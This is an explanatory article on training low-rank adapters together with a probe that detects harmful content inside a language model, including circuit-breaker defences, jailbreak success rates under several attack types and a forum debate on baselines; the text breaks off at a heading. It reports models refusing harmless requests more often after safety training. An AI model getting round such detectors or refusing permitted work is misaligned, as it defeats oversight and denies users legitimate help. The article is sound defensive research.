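# Training low-rank adapters and a probe together to detect harmful content while preserving a language model's capability

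## What are probes, low-rank adapters and harmfulness detection?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score, such as the probability that a text is harmful. Developers usually train a probe without changing the language model. They can also train it together with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model, so that the activations become easier to classify. But the model also uses these activations to generate text, so changes that improve detection can alter what it writes. Joint training therefore combines the detection objective with a penalty for changing the model's output.

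### Activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a running sum. The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and every layer adds two more vectors to it. One comes from an attention block, which gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and the other from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position as

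$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{feed\text{-}forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the activation (LN) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

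$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

Each position in the text attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its activations depend only on the text up to that point. A monitor can therefore score an unfinished answer. Each layer adds to the output of the earlier layers, so changing an early layer's weights also changes the activations of every later layer and the next-token probabilities.

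### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The training signal stops at the probe and never flows back into the model, so taking the measurement leaves the model as it was. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this harmful?", a linear probe computes

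$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation of one token at a chosen layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $h$ has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 trainable numbers. Training adjusts them until the labelled harmful examples score near 1 and the harmless ones near 0. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Joint training loses this guarantee, which requires fixed activations, because the adapters change the activations as they train.

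The formula scores one token, but an operator needs to classify a whole text. The simplest ways to score the text are to take the last token's score, the mean over all tokens, or the maximum. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 20 harmful ones that score 0.95, while the rest score 0.02. The probe flags the prompt if it uses the maximum, 0.95, but not if it uses the mean, which is about 0.04. However, using the maximum would also flag a harmless text in which a single stray token scored 0.95.

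Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, where they trained probes to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. Their mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried. A probe trained the same way did much better when they replaced the mean with the highest value of a moving average in which each new token counts for half. In the example above, one stray token would raise the moving average only to about 0.49, while five harmful tokens in a row would raise it to 0.92. For last-token scoring, they appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, so that the final activation would contain the information the probe needed.

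*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes more elaborate schemes, in which a softmax over the token scores or a second learned projection determines how much each token counts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that such learned weighting flags too many harmless texts when the input is long, and they went back to a form of maximum. Comparing two probes therefore partly compares their aggregation rules, unless both use the same rule.

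### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, began as a cheap way to specialise a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a weight matrix needs during such training is simple enough for two thin matrices to express. They freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and use

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in its place. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the change. Training updates only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model is at first identical to the original, and any difference in its behaviour comes from the training.

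A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million fixed weights. An adapter of rank $r$ trains $r$ times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). At rank 16, that is $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$ numbers, or 0.8% as many as the matrix holds.

That one adapter still has 32 times as many trainable numbers as a linear probe, which has 4,097, and working systems adapt many matrices at once. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) added adapters of rank 32 to the attention blocks of a model with 8 billion parameters. These adapters had about 10 million parameters in total, roughly two thousand times as many as a linear probe. When a jointly trained probe beats a linear one, part of the reason may be that it has far more trainable parameters.

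After training, a developer can merge the adapter into the model by adding $BA$ to $W_0$. Hu and colleagues point out that the merged model runs as fast as the original, and that subtracting $BA$ restores the old weights. The developer can also keep the adapter separate and switch it on for some computations and off for others.

### What harmfulness detection classifies

A detector may judge the user's prompt, a partial response, or the finished response, and the definition of harm depends on which one it judges. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from the Qwen team, counts a prompt as unsafe if it raises a harmful topic or tries to elicit an unsafe answer. It counts a response as unsafe if it delivers harmful information or advice.

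Judging a partial response is harder, because the evidence may be in tokens the model hasn't generated yet. *FreoStream* (2026) gives this as the reason streaming detectors block sensitive but harmless answers and miss some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a separate guard model with a linear classification head. Under its policy, a response that refuses and then complies is unsafe, even though the opening refusal is safe on its own.

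In an experiment, "harmful" means whatever the people or models who labelled the data took it to mean. For BeaverTails, the dataset on which Elesedy and colleagues trained, crowdworkers sorted about 30,000 pairs of prompts and responses into 14 categories of harm. A pair counts as harmful if it falls into any category, and some pairs appear more than once with conflicting labels. The Qwen team had several of its language models vote on labels and checked the results against human annotation. It also added a "controversial" label for content on which reasonable policies differ. *Kelp* (2025) uses a single language model to label data, which its developers chose because it agreed with human judgment in 97% of cases. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead had language models generate harmful and harmless examples from a constitution, a document that sets out permitted and restricted content.

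The mix of training examples also affects what a detector flags. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, its detector began to pass borderline content it had previously flagged. Some of a detector's measured errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as harmful, and improving its activations will not remove them.

### Why a monitor inside the model is cheaper

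A separate guard model has to process the conversation again with its own weights. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that filtering for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running the system. Kramár and colleagues note that the cost can double if the guard model is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it adds little more than one multiplication per activation entry.

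The 0.1% overhead that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give for their probes is only illustrative, because the true architecture is confidential. In measurements, the detector in Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) increased total running time by 0.82% to 2.26%. It scores text as the model generates it, using the activations of an unchanged model with 122 billion parameters, and is considerably more complex than a linear probe.

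### How to measure detection

The most common measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, which some papers write as AUC. It is the probability that the detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient for research because it doesn't require a threshold, but an operator has to choose one to use the detector. The threshold determines the detector's recall, which is the share of harmful examples it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless examples it flags.

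Because harmful exchanges are rare, the false positive rate is a more pressing concern than recall. If a service handles a million exchanges a day and 100 are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags 99,990 harmless exchanges, or 1,111 false alarms for every true one. A stricter threshold might lower recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The detector would then catch 60 harmful exchanges and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or 17 for every true one.

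AUROC barely reflects performance in this strict range, because false positive rates below 1% account for only one hundredth of the area it measures. A detector that catches nothing in that range can still reach 0.99. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use a version with a logarithmic scale, over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Others report recall at one fixed false positive rate. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) set that rate at 10%. They look for invented names, dates and citations, and classify individual entities rather than conversations.

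A false positive rate of 10% is adequate for comparing detectors, but no chat service could block text at that rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, that even this limited its use, and that its successor flagged 0.05%. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate on ordinary use.

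A detector's measured performance also depends on which harmless examples it is tested on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested frozen-activation probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. Two papers can therefore both report recall at a 1% false positive rate on tests of quite different difficulty.

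### How to measure capability

A probe that reads a frozen model's activations doesn't change the model's text, but an adapter can, so researchers have to check that the adapted model keeps its capability. They usually start with a knowledge benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) averages scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (a test of instruction following), and reports the result relative to the original model.

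Multiple-choice accuracy can stay level while the model's prose gets worse, so researchers also run pairwise preference tests. Obeso and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the adapted and original models' answers to a set of prompts called Arena-Hard-Auto, where a 50% win rate means neither model is preferred overall. They also measured KL divergence, which is zero when the two models' next-token probabilities are identical and grows as the adapted model's move away from the original's.

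A model trained to detect harmful content should be tested separately for refusals of harmless requests. Training on harmful text could easily make the model more reluctant to discuss similar topics, and neither MMLU nor a general preference test would necessarily show this. Benchmarks such as OR-bench collect prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used OR-bench to test their classifiers for false positives, and the same prompts can show whether the model itself refuses more often after training.

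### Three ways to build the detector

A frozen-activation probe trains only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. It takes almost no compute to run and cannot harm the model's text, but it can only use information already in the activations. *PGuard* uses a larger detector of the same kind and calls it a "side path", though the detector contains no adapter.

When an adapter is merged into the model's weights, it is active both when the model generates text and when the probe computes its score. Obeso and colleagues place adapters in every layer up to the probe, which sits at about 95% of the model's depth. A single pass through the model produces both the next token and the score. Because the adapter can change the text the model generates, a retention loss is needed to limit the change. This is the part of the training objective that penalises departures from the original model.

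A side-path adapter with a probe separates harmfulness detection from text generation. In LoRA-Guard, which Elesedy and colleagues built to detect harmful content, the adapters are active only while the system computes a harmfulness score. When they are off, the model is exactly the original chat model. This requires extra computation, because the probe needs activations computed with the adapters on, so the model has to process the text a second time after generating it.

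## Where did the proposal to train them together come from?

The idea of training adapters and a harmfulness probe together came out of a 2024 argument about circuit breakers. This defence uses adapters to disrupt the model's activations on harmful text so that the model can't go on writing it, rather than to produce a score. One researcher doubted that it would work better than an ordinary probe. When the probe did worse in a comparison, a commenter pointed out that it had far fewer trainable parameters and proposed joint training as a fairer test.

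### Representation rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the defence in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting*, later published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argue that refusal training leaves the model's ability to write harmful text intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use it. Their method, representation rerouting (RR), targets the model's activations while it processes or writes such text. They expect these activations to be much the same whichever attack causes them, so the training needs no examples of attacks.

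RR trains on a harmful set and a retain set. For the harmful set, an uncensored language model wrote short requests and answers that comply with them. The retain set holds ordinary conversations and a collection of prompts that test for exaggerated refusal. Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, and a refusal doesn't produce the activations that RR is supposed to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the request and keep the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

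Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activation on a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ the activation of the model with adapters. On a harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_s)\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two activations. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the maximum removes any reward for going past a right angle. On a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the retention loss is the distance between the two activations:

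$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Training minimises $c_s\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reroute}} + c_r\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$, where the weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ change during training. Since a new adapter has no effect, the rerouting loss starts at 1 and the retention loss at 0. The retention loss starts to constrain training only when the adapter's changes also affect how the model processes ordinary text.

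Zou and colleagues write that they put most of the weight on rerouting at first and then shift it towards retention. In the version of the paper with the earlier title, the algorithm shifts the weight the other way, which is probably a mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which re-implements RR as a comparison method, uses the order in the written description.

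The original set-up put adapters in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20 and applied the losses to the activations at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU. The 2026 re-implementation needed 500 steps on its models to reroute harmful activations without losing performance on the retain set.

Zou and colleagues tested RR on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours, both without an attack and under nine kinds of attack. On average, RR reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3's average over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell only from 68.8 to 68.3. But both models lost about two points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and Llama-3 refused 6.2% of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

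### Roger's forecast

Fabien Roger, who later co-wrote Anthropic's study of low-compute harmfulness probes, responded on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He objected that the paper had no comparison with simple probing. He reasoned that an adapted model that scrambles its activations only on harmful text must contain a classifier that distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. A probe at a nearby layer should then be able to detect the same information, and the developer could use it to stop the answer. He gave a probability of 0.7 that good probing with the same training and evaluation data would match or beat RR.

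Roger also said that in a fair test, the probe should read every token of the model's answer and use something like the maximum score. The attacker should try to fool the probe as well as the model, because attacks that ignore the probe make it look stronger than it is. Likewise, attacks on RR should target whatever internal classifier it relies on. He suspected that RR looked robust partly because scrambled activations are hard for gradient-based attacks to optimise against.

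Someone posting as Dan H, evidently one of the paper's authors, replied that the team had thought of trying a detector but hadn't got around to it. He thought it might perform about as well as RR and said he might run one that weekend. The team later released its code along with a probing experiment.

### RR against harmfulness probes

For this experiment, Zou and colleagues trained two frozen-activation probes on the same harmful and retain sets: a linear probe and an MLP, a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Both read the activations of the answer's tokens, at layer 16 in Mistral and at the final layer in Llama-3. If any token scored above the threshold, the system stopped the answer and gave a refusal. Zou and colleagues chose the threshold so that the false positive rate on the 500 harmless requests would roughly match RR's.

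The first column of numbers gives the percentage of harmless requests refused. The other columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better in every column.

| Model and defence | Harmless requests refused | No attack | Manual attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack | Embedding-space attack | Average, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 2.0 | 57.8 | 77.4 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 80.4 |
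| Mistral, linear probe | 3.6 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 17.2 |
| Mistral, MLP probe | 3.6 | 12.5 | 5.2 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistral, RR | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3, original | 2.2 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.4 | 44.5 | 80.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3, linear probe | 6.2 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3, MLP probe | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
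| Llama-3, RR | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

Each average here is the mean of the five columns before it. Zou and colleagues report averages of 80.6 and 19.0 for the original Mistral model and its linear probe, but these don't match their own figures for the five settings and make the linear probe look slightly worse than it was.

Even the linear probe stopped most of the harmful answers, but RR let the fewest through on average on both models. Its lead was clear on Llama-3, where it did best in all five settings. On Mistral, the MLP probe did better than RR against manual and embedding-space attacks. The linear probe trailed RR most on Mistral when requests involved no attack, with 16.6% of harmful answers getting through against RR's 4.9%. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks were not designed to evade the probes. This should have favoured the probes, but they still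 did worse than RR on average.

Roger marked his forecast as false because RR had beaten a competent linear probe on the same data. He did so even though he had allowed six months for a probe to catch up and had asked for attacks aimed at RR's internal classifier, which this comparison didn't include. A later commenter in the thread pointed to an attack aimed directly at the rerouting objective and reported that it worked well.

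He then spent a day running the released code. He thought the linear probe was reasonable, since it used a well-chosen layer, took the maximum score over the answer's tokens, and had strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Its training set was smaller than RR's, but he judged that this made no significant difference.

Roger also predicted that RR would be much weaker when the attack came before the request instead of after it. He tested this with an embedding-space attack on 50 prompts against Llama-3 with RR, and measured success rates of 56% and 50%, down from 82% and 81% without the defence. The two rates with RR differ by only three prompts, so the prediction failed. Both are far above the 9.6% in the table. Roger attributed this to his reliance on an automated judge; Zou and colleagues also used one, but checked its verdicts by hand. Differences of a few points between RR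 and a probe therefore mean little unless the same judge scored both.

When Roger tried the adapted Llama-3, it usually refused at the start and rarely stopped in the middle of an answer. He called it a surprisingly strong classifier of harmful prompts and said he didn't know why it beat other prompt classifiers. He still expected probes to do about as well as RR if someone put as much work into them as Zou and colleagues had put into RR. He wrote that he would be surprised if training on a proxy objective generalised better than training a classifier directly.

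### The proposed baseline

A commenter then asked whether RR had won because it had more parameters to train. With rank 16, which two later re-implementations use, adapters in layers 0 to 20 of Llama-3-8B have about 27.5 million trainable parameters, while the linear probe has 4,097 and the MLP probe about 264,000. The experiment changed both the training objective and the number of trainable parameters, so it couldn't show which of the two accounted for RR's lead.

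The commenter proposed a baseline to separate the effect of RR's extra parameters from the effect of disrupting the activations. It would keep RR's adapters and retention loss, add a linear classification head (a linear probe), and replace the rerouting loss with a classification loss for that head. If the jointly trained probe matched RR, the extra parameters would be enough to explain RR's lead. If RR still won, disrupting the activations would seem to have some advantage of its own. The commenter wanted this as a control for the RR experiment and said explicitly that it was not meant to make models more robust.

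Zou and colleagues had already come close to combining the two methods. They suggested that a probe could detect when RR had disrupted the activations, so that the system could stop and show the user a message. But their probe would be added after the adapters had been trained to disrupt the activations, whereas the commenter proposed training the adapters to make the probe more accurate.

The MLP probe's results give the commenter's explanation some support. It has about 65 times as many parameters as the linear probe, and it closed roughly half of the gap to RR on Mistral and over a third on Llama-3. But RR also applied its rerouting loss to both the request and the answer, while the probes trained only on the answer. Since the adapted Llama-3 mostly refused at the start, RR may have benefited from training on the request. For a clean comparison, the baseline would have to train on the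 same tokens as RR, and the commenter didn't specify which tokens or which layer the head should read.

Roger replied that he had quickly tried a LoRA-based classifier and that it had done worse than the linear probe. He suspected overfitting, since even a weakly regularised linear probe can easily classify the training set. He added that he might not have searched hard enough for good training settings. He also hadn't tried a loss that keeps the activations the same, which he thought might help as regularisation.

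This trial was informal, and Roger gave no scores, adapter sizes or training details for it. It also did not test the proposed baseline, because it left out the retention loss. At most, it is a reason to expect that joint training for harmfulness detection needs some care.

### One pass or two?

Roger also objected that the method would double the compute needed for inference. He assumed the system would run the model twice, once without the adapters to write the text and once with them to score it. The commenter answered that adapters can be merged into the model's weights. Roger then realised that the proposal included a loss to keep the model's behaviour the same, and agreed that a single pass would work.

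The compute required depends on which model writes the text. Roger's estimate of twice the compute holds if the original model writes the text and the adapted model then scores it in a full second pass. With a merged adapter, one pass is enough, but the adapted model writes the text.

He also suggested alternatives that need no second pass, including MLP probes, probes with an attention mechanism, and different training losses. He expected something like these to match RR, but perhaps only with as much tuning as RR had received, so he didn't think Zou and colleagues had been obliged to try it.

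### Has anyone run the baseline since?

Nobody seems to have published a test of the exact baseline, which would train RR's adapters and a classification head on RR's data and compare the result with RR itself. Researchers still retrain RR to compare it with other defences. *HARC* (2026) does so on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, alongside a related method called RepBend. Like RR, RepBend pushes activations on unsafe prompts away from the original ones and holds those on ordinary prompts in place. Its loss also includes a KL divergence term. These comparisons can show whether a new defence beats RR, but not why RR beat the probes.

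Anthropic's work on harmfulness detection has moved toward Roger's alternatives. In the study he co-wrote, Cunningham and colleagues either retrained the model's final layer as a detector or used linear probes. The retrained layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, while the linear probes matched a classifier 2% of the model's size. These results fit the idea that more trainable parameters can help, although the experiment used neither RR nor low-rank adapters.

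In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe linear and changed its training loss. They describe two exchanges that begin with the same harmless text, but only one becomes harmful. If every token carries the label of its whole exchange, the probe is trained to give opposite answers for identical activations. Their loss gives more weight to the tokens on which the probe is most confident of harm, so the shared opening has little effect on training. It also heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which in a streaming system would block the rest of a harmless answer.

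The nearest published test of joint training is for detecting hallucinated entities, not harmful content. Obeso and colleagues trained adapters and a probe together, with a KL penalty as the retention loss in some versions. Without a retention loss, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.85 for a linear probe. Leaving out the retention loss therefore doesn't always make an adapter-based detector worse than a linear probe. Roger's poor result may have been due more to his training settings, or to how different the HarmBench attacks were from his training data, than to the missing retention loss.

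## How are the adapter and the probe trained together?

Two detailed procedures for joint training come from hallucination detection. Obeso and colleagues look for invented entities in long answers. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, look for statements unsupported by the documents supplied with a question. A developer could use either procedure with harmfulness labels, but would have to rethink how to label the text and where to apply the penalty.

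### The combined loss

Joint training minimises a weighted average of the probe loss and the retention loss, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

The probe loss is usually binary cross-entropy. For one token with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and probe score $p$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}} = -\,y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

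The probe's loss is close to zero when the probe is confident and right, and grows without limit as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The probe learns nothing if $\lambda = 1$, and if $\lambda = 0$ nothing in the training loss protects the text the model generates.

Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not comparable. Obeso and colleagues use the formula above and set $\lambda$ to 0.01 in most of their experiments, which gives the probe loss 99 times the weight of the retention loss. Ridder and colleagues multiply the detection term by $\lambda$ instead and set it to 1, which corresponds to 0.5 in the formula above. The scale of each term also matters. Obeso and colleagues sum their probe loss over tokens but average their KL divergence, so a longer answer increases the probe loss but not the KL divergence.

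### One training step

Take Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. In Obeso and colleagues' set-up, the probe sits at layer 30, with adapters in the layers before it.

A training step begins with a forward pass on a labelled text, with the adapters on. At layer 30, the probe reads each token's activation and computes a score. The pass then continues to the last layer and produces the adapted model's next-token probabilities. If the retention loss compares the adapted model with the original, the same text goes through the model again with the adapters off. This second pass doesn't require another copy of the model, because the adapters leave the original weights unchanged. It also uses less memory than the first pass because it needs no gradients.

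The training program then computes both losses and works backwards to find how each trainable number should change. For a linear probe, the gradient of the probe loss with respect to the activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}}}{\partial h} = (p-y)\,w$$

Training moves the activation against this gradient. If a harmful token scores too low, its activation moves in the direction of the probe's weights $w$, and if a harmless token scores too high, its activation moves the opposite way. The gradient also passes back through the earlier layers, where it is used to update each adapter to produce that movement. It doesn't reach adapters above the probe, because those layers don't affect the probe's score.

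| Numbers that could change | Gradient from the probe loss | Gradient from a retention loss on the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights $w$ and $b$ | Yes | No |
| Adapters at or below the probe's layer | Yes | Yes |
| Adapters above the probe's layer | No | Yes |
| Original model weights | No update | No update |

Only the adapters below the probe learn from both the detection loss and the retention loss. Ridder and colleagues place their probe at the middle of the model but put adapters in every layer, so the adapters in the upper half learn only from the retention loss. These upper adapters cannot improve detection, but they could learn to undo some of the lower adapters' effect on the model's text.

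In the first step, a retention loss that compares the two passes has no gradient, because the new adapters have no effect yet. Only the probe loss updates the adapters, and it changes only the matrix $B$, because the gradient for $A$ is multiplied by $B$, which is still zero.

Ridder and colleagues have some evidence that the gradient from the detector makes hallucinated tokens easier to separate from other tokens. On Llama-2-7B, joint training raised the AUROC for this separation at the middle layer from 78.9% to 89.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, without a detector, did not improve it. However, the two versions were also trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the detector's effect.

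### The loss for one harmful token

Suppose the training text contains one harmful token, and the probe gives it a score of $p = 0.3$. The vocabulary has three tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the adapted model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The retention loss is the KL divergence from the original, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}} = -\ln 0.3 = 1.204$$

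$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.029$$

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\times 1.204+0.5\times 0.029 = 0.617$$

Retention still influences training even though the probe loss is about 41 times as large as the KL divergence, because the updates depend on the slopes of the losses rather than their sizes. The slope of the probe loss with respect to the probe's raw score is $p - y = -0.7$, while the steepest slope of the KL divergence with respect to any of the three next-token raw scores is 0.11. The first is about six times as steep as the second, and the weights between the adapter and each output can change this ratio further.

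Suppose a change to the adapter would raise the probe's score to 0.4 and the KL divergence to 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the total falls from 0.617 to 0.508, so training pushes the adapter towards the change. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the total rises from 0.147 to 0.182, so training pushes the adapter away from it.

### What each retention loss leaves free to change

The simplest retention loss is the ordinary next-token loss, $-\ln \pi'(x_t)$, where $\pi'(x_t)$ is the probability the adapted model gives to the actual next token. It needs no reference pass, but it trains the model to predict the training text rather than to stay close to the original model. In the example, if the text continues with the first token, the adapter's change raises this loss from 0.357 to 0.511. If the text continues with the second token, the same change lowers the loss from 1.609 to 1.204, so training would encourage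 the model to move away from the original. The KL divergence is 0.029 in both cases.

When Ridder and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with this loss, the share of its responses that contained hallucinations fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 23.0% to 45.2%. Half of the questions had no answer in the documents, so these changes were an improvement, and over 98% of the responses were still well formed. Ridder and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clearer separation of the activations, but acknowledge that they did not monitor performance on other benchmarks. A developer who wants to detect harmful content without changing what the model refuses could not rely on a loss that allows shifts this large.

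KL divergence compares the adapted probabilities $\pi'$ with the original ones $\pi$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\Vert\,\pi) = \sum_v \pi'(v)\ln\frac{\pi'(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

This penalty keeps the adapted model's predictions close to the original's, including its mistakes and its tendency to refuse. The internal activations can change as long as the next-token probabilities stay the same. The size of the penalty depends on the order of the two distributions. In the order above, which Obeso and colleagues use, the penalty is large when the adapted model gives substantial probability to a token that was very unlikely before. In the opposite order, it is large when the adapted model nearly rules out a token that was likely before. The two orders give 0.029 and 0.027 in the example, but they can differ much more when the probabilities are extreme.

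KL divergence is averaged over tokens, so it can be low even when the model has changed in an important way. The first word of an answer often determines whether the model refuses or complies. If the divergence at that word is 2 and the rest of a 500-token answer is unchanged, the average is only 0.004. The measurement also uses fixed text, so it can miss changes that appear when the adapted model starts an answer differently and ends up in contexts that the training text never covered.

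A developer can also penalise the squared distance between the old and new activations at a chosen layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \lVert h-h'\rVert_2^2$$

If the distance is zero at every position in the text and there are no adapters above that layer, the model's output is the same as before. The penalty is stricter than requiring equal output, because it also penalises changes that have no effect on the output. It can also prevent the probe from improving. If the penalty applies at the probe's own layer and the distance reaches zero on some text, the probe receives the same input on that text as a frozen-activation probe would. Joint training can then help only through changes on other text, or through changes small enough to incur little penalty.

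The retention term in RR is an unsquared distance. Its gradient has the same size however small the deviation is, so it pushes even tiny deviations back towards zero. A squared distance would allow many small changes but strongly penalize large ones, because its gradient shrinks with the deviation.

### When detection and retention conflict

A small example shows why joint training can find information that a probe on frozen activations misses, and when this has a downside. Each token has two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The feature $x_1$ is unrelated to harm, and $x_2$ is 1 for harmful tokens and 0 for harmless ones. The frozen layer copies $x_1$ and discards $x_2$, so its activation is $(x_1, 0)$. No probe on this activation can do better than chance.

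A rank-one adapter can restore the missing feature. Leaving out the scaling constant, the adapted layer is

$$W_0+BA = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&s\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&s\end{pmatrix}$$

The activation is now $(x_1, s\,x_2)$, and for any nonzero $s$, a probe that reads the second coordinate separates the two classes perfectly.

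If the output layer uses only the first coordinate, the next-token probabilities are the same for every value of $s$. Detection can then improve while the KL divergence stays at zero and the next-token loss doesn't change. But the squared activation distance on a harmful token is $s^2$, so that loss would penalise the adapter even though the model's output is unchanged.

If the output layer reads both coordinates, the adapter also changes the text. Suppose that there are only two possible next tokens, that the difference between their raw scores is the sum of the two coordinates, and that $x_1$ is zero. The original model gives each token a probability of 0.5. With $s = 1$, the probabilities on harmful text become 0.73 and 0.27, and the KL divergence is 0.111. The probe loss pushes $s$ away from zero, and the retention loss pulls it back toward zero.

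The probe can ease this conflict by amplifying a weak signal. With $s = 0.1$, the KL divergence falls to about 0.001, and a probe with ten times the weight on the second coordinate gives the same scores as before. In a real model, many other features contribute to the same activation, so a larger probe weight amplifies them too. A penalty on large probe weights also limits this amplification. The conflict is therefore most serious when the harmfulness signal must be strong to stand out, and when it lies in directions that affect the next token.

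### Which text to protect

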